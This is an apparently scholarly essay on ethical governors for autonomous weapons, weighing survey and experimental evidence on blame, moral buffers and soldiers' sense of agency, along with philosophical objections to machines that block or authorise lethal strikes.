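In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report an online survey from 2007 with 430 usable responses. They asked who would be responsible if a soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot made a lethal error. The table gives the share of respondents who considered each party "significantly" or "very significantly" responsible. Figures in brackets are for the 127 respondents with military experience.

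| Party | Soldier's error | Controlled robot's error | Autonomous robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 86% (80%) | 89% (85%) | Not asked |
| Senior military | 71% (64%) | 68% (60%) | 77% (71%) |
| Politicians | 44% (41%) | 48% (46%) | 58% (53%) |
| Robot's designer | Not asked | 40% (35%) | 71% (72%) |
| Robot itself | Not asked | 18% (10%) | 41% (33%) |

When the soldier no longer controls the robot, much more blame goes to the designer. Respondents with military experience held designers and senior officers almost equally responsible for an autonomous robot's error. Of these respondents, 44% accepted autonomous robots in situations that involve taking life, compared with 33% of the whole sample, but 79% accepted human soldiers in the same situations. About 60% of them thought that a robot may refuse an unethical order, while 27% disagreed.

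The respondents chose to take part, 89% were men, and over half had experience in robotics research. About half of those with military experience were robotics researchers too, so their answers may not reflect ordinary soldiers' views. The question about autonomous robots offered no option for the operator who launched the machine, so the survey can't show how much blame people would assign to someone who had signed the advisor's final screen.

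In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky* to compare how people blame humans and machines. In the story, terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing and commanders have approved a missile strike, but a child is in the blast zone. In the first study, 720 online participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. They judged whether the decision was morally wrong and assigned blame from 0 to 100.

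Of the participants who read about the AI, 29% rejected the idea of a machine as a moral decision maker, as did 51% of those who read about the drone. The researchers excluded these participants. Among the rest, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines, more people thought launching was wrong (28%) than cancelling (20%). After adjusting for overall differences between the agents and between the decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less.

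A second study, with 549 participants, found the same pattern for the pilot and the AI, with a difference of 9.6 points each way. About 83% of participants thought that each should launch, so they held the two to the same standard. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of the chain of command, which excuses him for carrying out an approved strike but not for cancelling one. In a third study, with 556 participants, they told some people that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

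These effects are small and were found among members of the public, and no version of the story includes a governor or an override. But if soldiers and their superiors judge in the same way, an operator who stops an approved shot may be blamed more than a governor that blocks it. The operator would then have a reason to keep quiet and rely on the machine to block shots.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that when a human and a machine share control of a car, people blame the machine less than the human for failing to step in after the other makes a mistake. The study leaves open whether this holds for military personnel. If it does, an operator who fails to stop a wrongful shot can expect more blame than the governor that approved it, even if the operator had only a second to look.

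## Does a governor take moral judgement away from people?

Some critics would object to governors even if a force could always say who was to blame. They object that a governor externalises moral judgement, meaning that it moves the decision whether an act is right from the person involved to a device or procedure outside that person. The objection combines four claims:

- Following a rule is not judging, so a governor's shots are lawful in appearance only.
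- The owner of a steam engine wants it kept within limits, but an army may want its weapons' limits loosened.
- Killing is permissible only for the right reasons, and a machine can't act for reasons.
- Once a device has approved an act, the people around it stop asking whether the act is right.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim that people stop asking is a prediction about psychology, so it needs evidence about how people behave.

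### Blocking a shot and authorising one

How much judgement a governor takes away from people depends on who or what proposes the shot. Suppose a pilot watching a video feed decides to fire at a truck, and a governor stops the missile because a clinic is too close. A blocking governor like this one can only prevent a shot that a person has already judged. Now suppose targeting software proposes the same shot, and the weapon fires as soon as the governor has found no violation. This is an authorising governor, because its approval releases the weapon, and nobody has judged this particular shot.

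A governor may use the same code whether a person or a program proposes the attack. Arkin's summary of his design, reposted in FoAM's *Robot ethics*, lists "post facto suppression of unethical behavior". His prototype suppressed proposals that came from software, so an attack it allowed could go ahead without anyone considering it individually. The prototype also did more than veto attacks, since it required an obligation to fire and chose the weapon and the release point.

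Strictly speaking, it is the armed force that removes the pilot, not the governor. Defenders of governors tend to compare an aircraft that has an authorising governor with the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, which apparently had no separate legal check. On that comparison, the governor adds a safeguard and takes away no human judgement. Critics tend to compare the same aircraft with a piloted one, and on that comparison it has lost the person who would have looked at the target. If a force would have kept the pilot had there been no governor, it can't fairly use the Zaporizhzhia drones as its baseline.

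### Following a rule and judging a case

An essay on Oxford University's politics blog applies the point about rules directly to Arkin's governor. Its argument runs:

1. An act has legal or ethical significance only if it follows from an agent's conscious judgement.
2. Judging means choosing between meaningful alternatives and bearing responsibility for the choice and its consequences.
3. A governor only runs a calculation.
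4. So a governor's shots may match what the law requires, but they are not lawful or ethical acts.

The essay points out that a stone also complies with the ban on killing, but its compliance has no legal or ethical significance. A drone pilot in Nevada may watch a man in Pakistan for days, see him with his family, and then decide whether to kill him, so the person who acts still makes the judgement despite the physical distance. An autonomous governor instead treats the man as a data point. The essay predicts that people will one day debate a right "to be killed by human hands". Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, likewise argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

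This seems right about the machine, and Arkin could accept it, since he doesn't expect machines to have human moral reasoning any time soon. But it doesn't follow that the shots only appear lawful. A guided missile makes no judgements, yet a strike with one can be lawful, because the law applies to the people who plan and order it. The argument also needs the premise that no person's judgement covers the shot.

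One reply is that the law already limits how far soldiers can act on their own judgement. A soldier who sincerely believes that a prisoner deserves to die still commits a crime by killing him. Soldiers also follow many rules they did not write, such as an order not to fire within 500 metres of a village. This is a good defence of a blocking governor, which adds a prohibition and leaves the rest to the soldier. It is a weaker defence of an authorising governor, because the law mostly restricts killing and leaves soldiers free to hold fire. A gunner who sees an enemy soldier waving a torn shirt can guess that he is surrendering and choose not to shoot. If the gunner isn't there and the software doesn't recognise the shirt as a signal, the rule against attacking people who surrender won't be enough to protect the enemy soldier.

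Another reply is that legislators, lawyers and commanders have already done the judging. Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA) that these weapons extend human decisions. In his view, people decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much collateral damage is acceptable, and it is an empirical question whether the machine can apply those judgements reliably. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial, since in each case we rely on an agent we don't directly control. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, separates the programmer's "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. Like the programmer, an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions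 doesn't choose which soldier dies.

The mortar comparison depends on the weapon being able to tell combatants from civilians. Leveringhaus grants this for the sake of argument but doubts it in practice. People who order mortar fire have at least judged that the enemy holds the position, whereas a weapon that searches for people has to classify each one. Mistaking a farmer for a soldier is worse than choosing between two lawful targets. We can leave hard cases to a police officer because the officer can judge them. MacIntosh makes an exception for the limits of robot technology at a given time, but much of the dispute is about those limits.

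The Oxford essay answers that engineers only supply possibilities for action and pass no judgement in the relevant circumstances. How well this answer works depends on the rule. If lawyers have put a hospital on a no-strike list, little remains to judge when the aircraft arrives. But whoever set the limit for "low" collateral damage could not judge the case of the taxi beside the convoy in advance. The pilot still has to judge it under a blocking governor, but under an authorising one nobody does unless the system is designed to refer such cases to a person.

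### The army and the steam engine

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the name "governor". He argues that the original governor involved no conflicting interests, whereas anyone who designs or operates an armed robot has interests that conflict with its limits. He concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

A mill owner has no reason to disable an engine's governor, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck the owner's machinery. But if a weapon's governor blocks ten attacks in a week and the enemy advances, the commander has a strong reason to lower one of its thresholds. The contrast isn't perfect, because some nineteenth-century steamboat crews tied down their safety valves to gain speed. Those crews put themselves at risk of a boiler explosion, though, whereas the people most at risk from a lowered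 threshold are civilians near the target, who have no say in the weapon's settings.

The strongest objection to Matthias's argument is that armies have their own interest in restraint. An army that kills unlawfully can lose allies, face prosecutions and turn a population against it, and armies already employ lawyers who tell commanders what they may not attack. The clash of interests therefore doesn't make control impossible, but a governor restrains its owner only as long as the owner accepts the restraint, unless someone outside the chain of command holds one of the keys. This applies to both kinds of governor. If a force loosens a blocking governor, each shot still depends on a person's judgement, whereas loosening an authorising governor lets the weapon make more attacks that nobody has judged.

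Matthias also objects to treating ethics as feedback control. Just as Watt's device corrected any departure from a set speed, an ethical governor is meant to correct departures from a "reference ethical action", as if the right action were already known. Matthias argues that this overlooks conscience and dissent, which he considers central to morality. It also confuses law, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules with one another. For example, a commander may forbid firing before dawn only to preserve surprise. A governor that enforces this order blocks fire for a tactical reason, not an ethical one.

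In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias cites the Kosovo rules of engagement quoted in Arkin's book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes an enemy aircraft flying within enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as covering civil aircraft too, so he considers the rules contradictory and unfit to bind a machine. Arkin's design would handle this conflict because its prohibitions always take priority over its obligations. An airliner would be safe if the software recognised it as civilian. Still, the example shows how much these rules rely on a reader who understands their purpose.

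Matthias's objection about democratic control is harder to answer. He says that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and a few developers write secret code that is supposed to implement them. He asks who has checked that the code matches the rules, and whether the enemy may read it, since the enemy has an interest in being treated morally. He argues that morality is meant to be impartial, but an impartial governor would sometimes favour the other side, so the military will prefer an interpretation that favours its own. He wants public code, democratic approval, and independent designers.

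Publishing all of a governor's rules and code would tell an enemy where to hide, for example by putting an observer in a monastery tower. Inspectors with security clearance could check the code without publishing it, although that would not satisfy the enemy. Human judgement isn't transparent either, since nobody can read a pilot's mind. But a bias in the code affects the whole fleet, not just the missions of one prejudiced pilot.

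Matthias illustrates the value of dissent with people who refused orders under the Third Reich and soldiers who refused to shoot at fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. In both cases, he argues, obedient robots would have fired. When Reisener and Lehr raise the American surveys of soldiers' misconduct, he replies that some shoppers steal, but nobody suggests that only machines should shop. Leveringhaus develops a similar idea, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often declined, out of pity or mercy, to shoot at an enemy they were allowed to kill, but nobody can revise the decision to kill once a weapon is operating without human supervision.

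A governor can also block an order, and an officer can't threaten it with prison. If a government orders its robots to fire on a crowd, a rule against attacking civilians would block the order. But the same government probably controls the rules, which is the clash of interests Matthias describes. A blocking governor is better here, because a soldier can still refuse after someone has switched off the rule. Neither kind of governor can show mercy to a lawful target unless somebody has coded the exception. Leveringhaus accepts that the loss of mercy isn't decisive, because enemy combatants have no right to mercy and saving enough lives could outweigh its loss.

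### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. John Danaher examines the part of their case that concerns rules in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). The three philosophers argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce such judgement to a list of principles, and that people can't do this. They rely partly on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that any set of moral rules, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically.

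Danaher thinks both premises are uncertain. A machine might learn moral distinctions from many sample cases, without anyone writing the principles down, or engineers might one day emulate a human brain. These possibilities support the case for autonomous weapons in general more than the case for governors, because a governor that learned its ethics from examples would not have rules that people can inspect.

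The argument from right reasons applies even if a machine always selects the targets that a good soldier would select:

1. In a just war, those who decide to kill must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it lacks the attitudes that this requires.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when the target is a legitimate one.

Purves and his co-authors support the first premise with an imagined soldier who joins a just war to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He shoots only enemy combatants and breaks no rules of war, but most people still find his conduct troubling. A soldier with no moral feeling at all is troubling too, and Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon resembles him. They don't treat the objection as absolute. A weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might still be justified,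 although the moral reason against using it would remain.

The usual reply is that victims care about outcomes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 selections, the soldier would select 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the other 150 to the victims' families by saying that the soldier had the right reasons. But the figures are invented, and no one has yet shown that a machine has such an advantage in battle. Even a real advantage might matter less than it sounds. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most unlawful deaths result from military strategy, not from rogue soldiers. If strategy caused 80% of them, a machine that carried out the same strategy without any individual misconduct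 could prevent at most 20%.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) gives another reply, which doesn't depend on error rates. The paper argues that if motives are what matters, it is better to deploy a weapon with no motives than real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Soldiers would be the better choice only in an ideal army, where all of them were certain to act for the right reasons. This argument answers the case of the hateful soldier better than the case of the soldier without feeling, whose motives were never bad.

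The deeper disagreement is about why killing in war is ever permissible. Leveringhaus describes one tradition in which this depends on the killer's intentions, and another in which it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, a machine's lack of reasons doesn't make the killing wrong. He also doubts that modern war meets the first, stricter standard. NATO bomber crews over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, and he finds it hard to imagine that they had the value of human life foremost in mind.

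Even philosophers sympathetic to the objection haven't settled why it matters morally that a machine, rather than a person, makes the decision. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped to devise the argument from right reasons, write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining this. Sparrow concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it.

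This argument does not count against a blocking governor. The pilot who fires has reasons, good or bad, and the governor has an effect only when it prevents the shot. It no more needs to act for the right reasons than a safety catch does. The argument does apply to an authorising governor, but it is really an objection to letting a machine select whom to kill, and adding a governor neither creates that problem nor solves it.

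### When people stop asking

The remaining claim is that when a screen shows that an attack has passed an ethical check, the crew may treat the moral question as settled and look less carefully. Nobody would then examine anything the rules don't cover. Whether this happens doesn't depend on whether the philosophical objections to governors succeed.

Matthias comes close to making this claim. He told Reisener and Lehr that the human "in the loop" is a distraction, because designers arrange the situation so that the person has no interest in contradicting the machine. His example is a robot that detects a muzzle flash and returns fire within a tenth of a second. This example shows that a person would have no time to object, not that the person has stopped caring.

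Riesen unintentionally gives a better reason to worry. He counts it as a benefit that autonomous weapons would move guilt away from young soldiers and spread it among commanders, companies and governments. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three civilians, approved either by one commander or by a panel of eleven. If the strike is wrong, he argues, it is better for the panel to have approved it, because the badness of being culpable grows faster than the amount of culpability. He concedes that shared responsibility might make a drone pilot less careful, but replies that it can't change how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true of the weapon, but people still choose its thresholds, draw its kill boxes and update its map, and sharing the blame might make them less careful too.

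Defenders can reply that a veto adds a second opinion and removes none. As a description of the design of a blocking governor, this is correct. Whether it remains true in use depends on how much the crew relaxes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crew working alone fails to stop 20% of unlawful shots. A governor fails to stop 10% of those that a coded rule covers, and all of those that no rule covers. If the failures are independent, these are the shares that get through:

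| Arrangement | Unlawful shots that a rule covers | Unlawful shots that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 20% | 20% |
| Blocking governor, crew as careful as before | 2% | 20% |
| Blocking governor, crew now misses 70% | 7% | 70% |
| Authorising governor, nobody checks | 10% | 100% |

A careful crew with a blocking governor does at least as well as a crew alone in both columns. A complacent crew with one does better than a crew alone on the shots that a rule covers and much worse on the rest. It lets more unlawful shots through in total if more than about 21% of unlawful shots fall outside the rules. For the authorising governor, the break-even point is only about 11%, because there is no second opinion. The real figures are unknown, and the share outside the rules probably varies greatly between a tank battle in a desert and a raid in a town.

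A blocking governor can also become almost an authorising one without any change to its software. If a pilot has to confirm fifty proposed attacks an hour and the governor has checked them all, the pilot may start to confirm whatever arrives, although the force's records would still show that a person decided on every shot.

Researchers could test this claim by giving crews a series of proposed attacks with planted errors, some that break a coded rule and some that no rule covers, and showing the governor's result to only half of the crews. If people stop questioning attacks that the governor approves, the crews who see an approval should catch fewer of the errors that no rule covers. Asking crews whether they felt responsible would not be enough, since a person can feel responsible and still not check. A second version could compare a screen that displays "ethical" with one that displays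 "no coded rule violated", to find out how much of the effect comes from the word. A short trial would miss any gradual loss of moral skill, so some crews would have to work with the governor for months before the test.

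## Whether soldiers still feel responsible

Crews might stop questioning attacks because they no longer feel that they carried them out themselves. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, proposed the "moral buffer" as a mechanism for this. A moral buffer is a device or procedure that comes between people and a harmful act and lets them distance themselves from it morally.

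Mary Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, wrote about computer interfaces for weapons and hospitals. One of her examples is APACHE, a program hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise. But if the program is usually right and the staff are overworked, a doctor may come to feel that the computer decided to switch off life support.

Cummings distinguishes the buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's conscience to do something reprehensible. A buffer can make disengagement easier, but because it is part of the equipment or the procedure, it could also affect a conscientious operator who does not want to give up responsibility.

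Part of her argument is about distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, volunteers believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Cummings reports that 35% refused to go on when the stranger was out of contact in another place, and 70% refused when he was close by. But a drone operator is far from the target with or without a governor. She also claims that people may treat a computer as an authority and pass some of their responsibility to it. This claim is more relevant here because the governor adds a verdict, but her evidence for it is thinner. It includes interviews in which 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

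Johnson (2026) renews this worry in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, arguing that AI which advises commanders could undermine their moral agency. Neither paper tests the claim, and a governor could weaken or strengthen an operator's sense of responsibility. Its approval might be a stronger buffer than APACHE's forecast, because it concerns whether the act is permissible. But when a governor blocks a shot and displays a clinic that the operator had missed, the operator may think harder about the next shot.

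### Feeling responsible and being responsible

To test the idea, researchers have to separate some things that everyday speech runs together:

| Term | Meaning | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility in fact | Whether the person must answer for the act | Orders, logs, law and moral argument |
| Felt responsibility | Whether the person believes they must answer for it | Ratings and interviews |
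| Sense of agency | The feeling of being the author of an act and its effects | Ratings, or estimates of time |

People's feelings of responsibility do not always match what they did or whether they are to blame. A clerk who carelessly leaves a clinic off the map may feel nothing when a bomb hits it. A driver may feel responsible for the rest of his life for a child who ran in front of his car, though nobody blames him. A soldier who shoots under threat knows that he pulled the trigger, but the shot may hardly feel like his own act.

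Ratings are easy to collect, but people can report more or less responsibility than they feel. *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, a 2024 study, notes that people who have harmed someone may report less agency to avoid blame. Officer cadets may overstate how responsible they feel, since an academy teaches them that officers accept responsibility.

Many researchers therefore add a measure called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily, the act and its effect seem closer together in time. In a typical test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds, someone who chose to press the key might estimate 350, while someone whose finger was pushed down by a machine might estimate 480. Subtracting the estimate from the true delay gives binding scores of 150 and 20, and researchers take a higher score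 as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants rarely know what the estimate is for, so they have little reason to distort it.

Psychologists disagree about what the effect measures, however. Some think it comes from seeing one event cause another, whoever caused it. The effect also doesn't directly measure whether someone is actually responsible. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) describes a reduced sense of agency as highly relevant to legal responsibility, for example when a manager coerces a worker into neglecting a duty. The reduced sense of agency may help explain why the worker obeyed, but a court would still have to decide whether the coercion excused the worker.

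### Belgian cadets and an AI adviser

The experiments closest to the military case come from a group at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and its partner universities. In a pilot study reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) asked 31 third- and fourth-year cadets, who had studied the law of war, to play drone operators.

Each cadet looked at a grid that represented a radar display. Grey squares marked groups of ten friendly soldiers, and a white square marked an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five friendly soldiers would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill friendly soldiers nearby. In the morally difficult trials, an attack put 10, 20 or 30 friendly soldiers at risk, with a probability from 10% to 50% depending on how close they were to the enemy. The other trials had either an enemy that could be attacked without risk to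 friendly soldiers or no enemy.

The cadets completed 45 trials at each of three levels of support. At the lowest level, they could click on the enemy to colour the danger zone around it. The middle level added a scale showing the risk to friendly troops. The highest level replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. With 20 soldiers at 30% risk, for example, an attack would kill six on average and holding fire would kill five, so the system recommended holding fire.

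After each choice the cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The type of trial had clear effects:

| Average result | Enemy, nobody else at risk | No enemy | Enemy, friendly troops at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 99.5% | 0.8% | 54.2% |
| Made the choice with the lowest expected losses | 99.3% | 99.2% | 84.0% |
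| Response time | 2.3 s | 2.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Binding score | 147 ms | 146 ms | 119 ms |

The cadets hesitated when friendly lives were at risk, which suggests that they took the dilemma seriously. The effects of the support were more mixed. The last column below gives partial eta squared, which compares the variation linked to a condition with the unexplained variation. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

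| Measure | Effect of more support | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | Fell from 84 (lowest level) to 72 (risk scale) and 59 (recommendation) | 0.36 |
| Choices with the lowest expected losses | 94.1%, 92.6% and 95.8%; only the last two differ significantly | 0.24 |
| Share of attacks | No significant change (p = 0.07) | 0.09 |
| Response time | No significant overall change | 0.02 |
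| Binding score | No significant change (p = 0.50) | 0.02 |

The ratings, unlike the binding scores, support the moral buffer. They fell by a large amount, even though cadets may tend to overstate their responsibility. Still, 59 is well towards the responsible end of a scale that starts at −100. The cadets may also have been right that the recommendation contributed to their decisions.

The result for attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the recommendations could have determined every choice without changing the share of attacks. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risks, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked in about half of the difficult trials, and on average the cadets attacked in 54% of them.

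The result for binding is hard to interpret too. With 31 participants, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. The cadets judged the delay before a tone, never learned how many people had died, and saw the soldiers only as grey squares. Salatino and colleagues also report that a flaw in their program may have divided the short and long delays unevenly among the types of trial. This casts doubt on the lower binding in the difficult trials, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between levels of support, because each level was meant to contain the same mix of delays.

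The pilot study can't show whether feeling less responsible leads to worse decisions. The system always recommended the choice with the lower expected losses, so nobody could do harm by relying on it too much. The dilemma also involved friendly troops and no civilians, although a governor exists mainly to protect civilians.

### Aggressive and conservative advice

In the main experiment of *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets again played drone operators in one morally difficult and two easier types of trial. The conditions this time were no AI, an "aggressive" AI and a "conservative" AI. This tests influence better, because the two AIs' advice leans in opposite directions and its effects can show up in the share of attacks. In the difficult trials, the advice did influence the cadets' decisions.

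The cadets also felt less responsible with either AI than without one. The conservative AI is more like a governor than the other AI is, since it favours restraint, so a machine may make people feel less responsible even if it doesn't urge them to kill. But the cadets could ignore the conservative AI, which they couldn't have done with a governor.

Binding was stronger in the difficult trials than in the easier ones, the reverse of the pilot's result. The flaw in the pilot's program may explain the reversal, but it would be unwise to rely much on findings about how binding changes in moral dilemmas until another group repeats the work. The fall in the ratings is better established. It appeared again in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), where 36 cadets and officers gave an average rating of 69 with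 AI advice and 75 without. However, all three results come from the same research group and academy.

Advice doesn't always change what people do. The Australian Army's research centre published experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without AI that analysed what they could see. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that the AI had no significant influence in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. This fits the Belgian pilot, in which the cadets almost always made the same choice in the easy trials. If advice matters mainly when people are unsure, operators are most likely to rely on a governor in hard cases, where its rules are least reliable.

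### When a person gives the order

Soldiers act under orders, and an order from a human can weaken their sense of agency. Judging a machine's effect therefore requires knowing how much agency soldiers feel without one.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander ordered the agent to give the victim real, painful shocks. Agents showed weaker binding, and so a weaker sense of agency, when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency was reduced as well. A shared act may therefore feel like neither person's own, even when both are plainly responsible.

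*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared civilians with junior cadets. Orders reduced the civilians' sense of agency, as before. Orders had no reliable effect on the cadets, but only because the cadets' sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. The researchers attribute this to the military environment. Civilians who thought themselves suited to military life had much the same results as other civilians. This counts against the idea that the army attracts people with a weak sense of agency, but doesn't rule it out, since those civilians had not joined.

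The finding may also explain why AI advice left binding unchanged in the Belgian pilot. If the cadets' sense of agency was already low, advice may not have been able to lower it much further. A study of civilians or experienced officers might give a different result. Groups trained in responsibility and accountability, such as officers, did not show the reduced sense of agency, according to *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*, a summary from CRCN, the Brussels centre where several of the researchers worked.

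*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. An officer who stops a shot that the governor has approved might likewise feel that the decision was not fully their own, but this is a guess, because nobody in the study was overruling a machine.

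Given these experiments, a soldier with a governor should be compared with a soldier under orders, not with someone who chooses freely. If a captain's order reduces agency as much as a governor does, the governor's effect is not new. The Belgian studies of AI advice can't show whether the two effects are equal, because they had no condition in which a human officer gave the same advice.

### Delegating to avoid the moral cost

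In these experiments the researchers decided whether a machine took part, but in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants choose. Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which then made the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code, but doing so made the experiment much longer.

About 35% of participants involved the AI anyway, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it. A control condition used the same procedure with a program that did not seem to be an agent, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from that of the procedure.

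Participants chose whether to involve the AI, and those whom the researchers classed as prosocial were more likely to do so. This is evidence against the possibility that people who involved the AI were less generous because selfish people were keener to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people have more guilt to avoid when they keep the money. If they are right, a moral buffer may appeal most to people with a conscience, whom it is especially important to keep alert beside a weapon.

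How people give instructions may matter too. Scientific American reports on a 2025 *Nature* paper that found, in experiments with thousands of people, that participants cheated more when they delegated a task to AI, especially if they could give instructions that didn't openly ask for cheating. A staff officer who would never order a strike on a family might find it easier to raise a governor's limit from "low" to "medium" damage.

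Keeping a few dollars is very different from killing someone, and neither experiment tested soldiers. Soldiers also usually can't choose whether to have a governor. The studies are good evidence that people use machines to make selfish acts easier, but weak evidence about how a crew would treat a machine meant to stop them.

### Testimony about Lavender

Evidence from real operations is scarce. The best-known comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, published in April 2024 by *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. The officers described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and produced names for possible attack. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Another said the machine did the work coldly, and that this made it easier.

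The remark about coldness sounds very much like a moral buffer, but the officers were anonymous, and people who talk to journalists may not be typical of their unit. They also had a reason to stress the machine's role, because they were describing their own part in killings that many people consider crimes. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

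Even if the testimony is accurate, it can't isolate the machine's effect. The same officer said everyone there had lost people in the attack of 7 October 2023. The officers also described pressure to produce targets and permissive limits on civilian deaths. Any of these could have made killing easier, even without the software.

Lavender also does nearly the opposite of what a governor does, since it nominates people to attack rather than restraining fire. The testimony would apply to a governor only if the crew treated its approval as a reason not to check the target themselves.

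### An experiment with a real veto

None of these studies tested a governor that vetoes shots. In the military experiments the machine gave advice, and in the money game it carried out people's decisions. The closest result comes from Faas and colleagues' study of civilian delivery drones, in which people who had only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. A governor that blocks a shot also leaves the soldier only one action, holding fire. But the drone study limited people's choices in an emergency rather than vetoing a decision they had already made.

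A commentary in War on the Rocks makes the distinction that a better experiment would need, between an AI "coach", which a soldier can ignore, and an "enforcer". The experiment would also have to separate the effect of a veto from the effect of a machine. Soldiers could play drone operators under five conditions:

| | Advice only | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| From a machine | The soldier can fire against it | The weapon stays locked |
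| From an officer | The soldier can fire against it | The weapon stays locked |
| From nobody | The soldier decides alone | Not applicable |

In every condition with a verdict, participants would see the same scenes and receive the same verdicts, so only the verdict's source and force would differ. Some of the approved attacks would kill civilians in a way that no coded rule covered, and participants would see the result. They would then rate separately how far they had caused the deaths, how responsible they were and how much blame they deserved.

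The researchers could compare binding only for shots that went ahead, since a blocked shot has no explosion to time, and the mix of delays would need to be the same in each condition. About 90 participants, each going through all five conditions in random order, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two conditions. The sample should include both junior soldiers and experienced officers, since earlier work suggests that they differ.

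If governors create a moral buffer, soldiers should feel less responsible for deaths the machine allowed than for deaths they caused alone. If an officer's veto has the same effect, then any gatekeeper creates the buffer, and replacing the governor with a person wouldn't help. The researchers should also record whether soldiers open a second image of the target before they fire. If soldiers report feeling less responsible but check the second image just as often, civilians may be no worse off, and the change would matter mainly for the soldiers.

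## Alienation from the act, from skill and from comrades

Alienation is a soldier's separation from their own acts, judgement, skills or comrades. One kind can occur without the others. A drone operator might grieve over every strike and still get out of the habit of asking whether a strike is right. Each kind also needs its own evidence:

| Separation from | What it might look like | What would count as evidence |
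|---|---|---|
| The act | An operator watches a strike that the governor allowed and feels it has nothing to do with them | Ratings of authorship, guilt and distress after strikes, with and without a governor |
| Moral skill | An officer can no longer recognise a wrongful shot without the governor's help | The same test of judgement before and after months of service, with the governor switched off |
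| Comrades | Soldiers help, confide in and correct one another less | Surveys of trust, and records of help given and misconduct stopped, in squads with and without a robot |

Most of the measurements come from drone crews who had no governor, so applying them to governors requires inference. Many of the other claims are arguments rather than findings.

### The cubicle warrior

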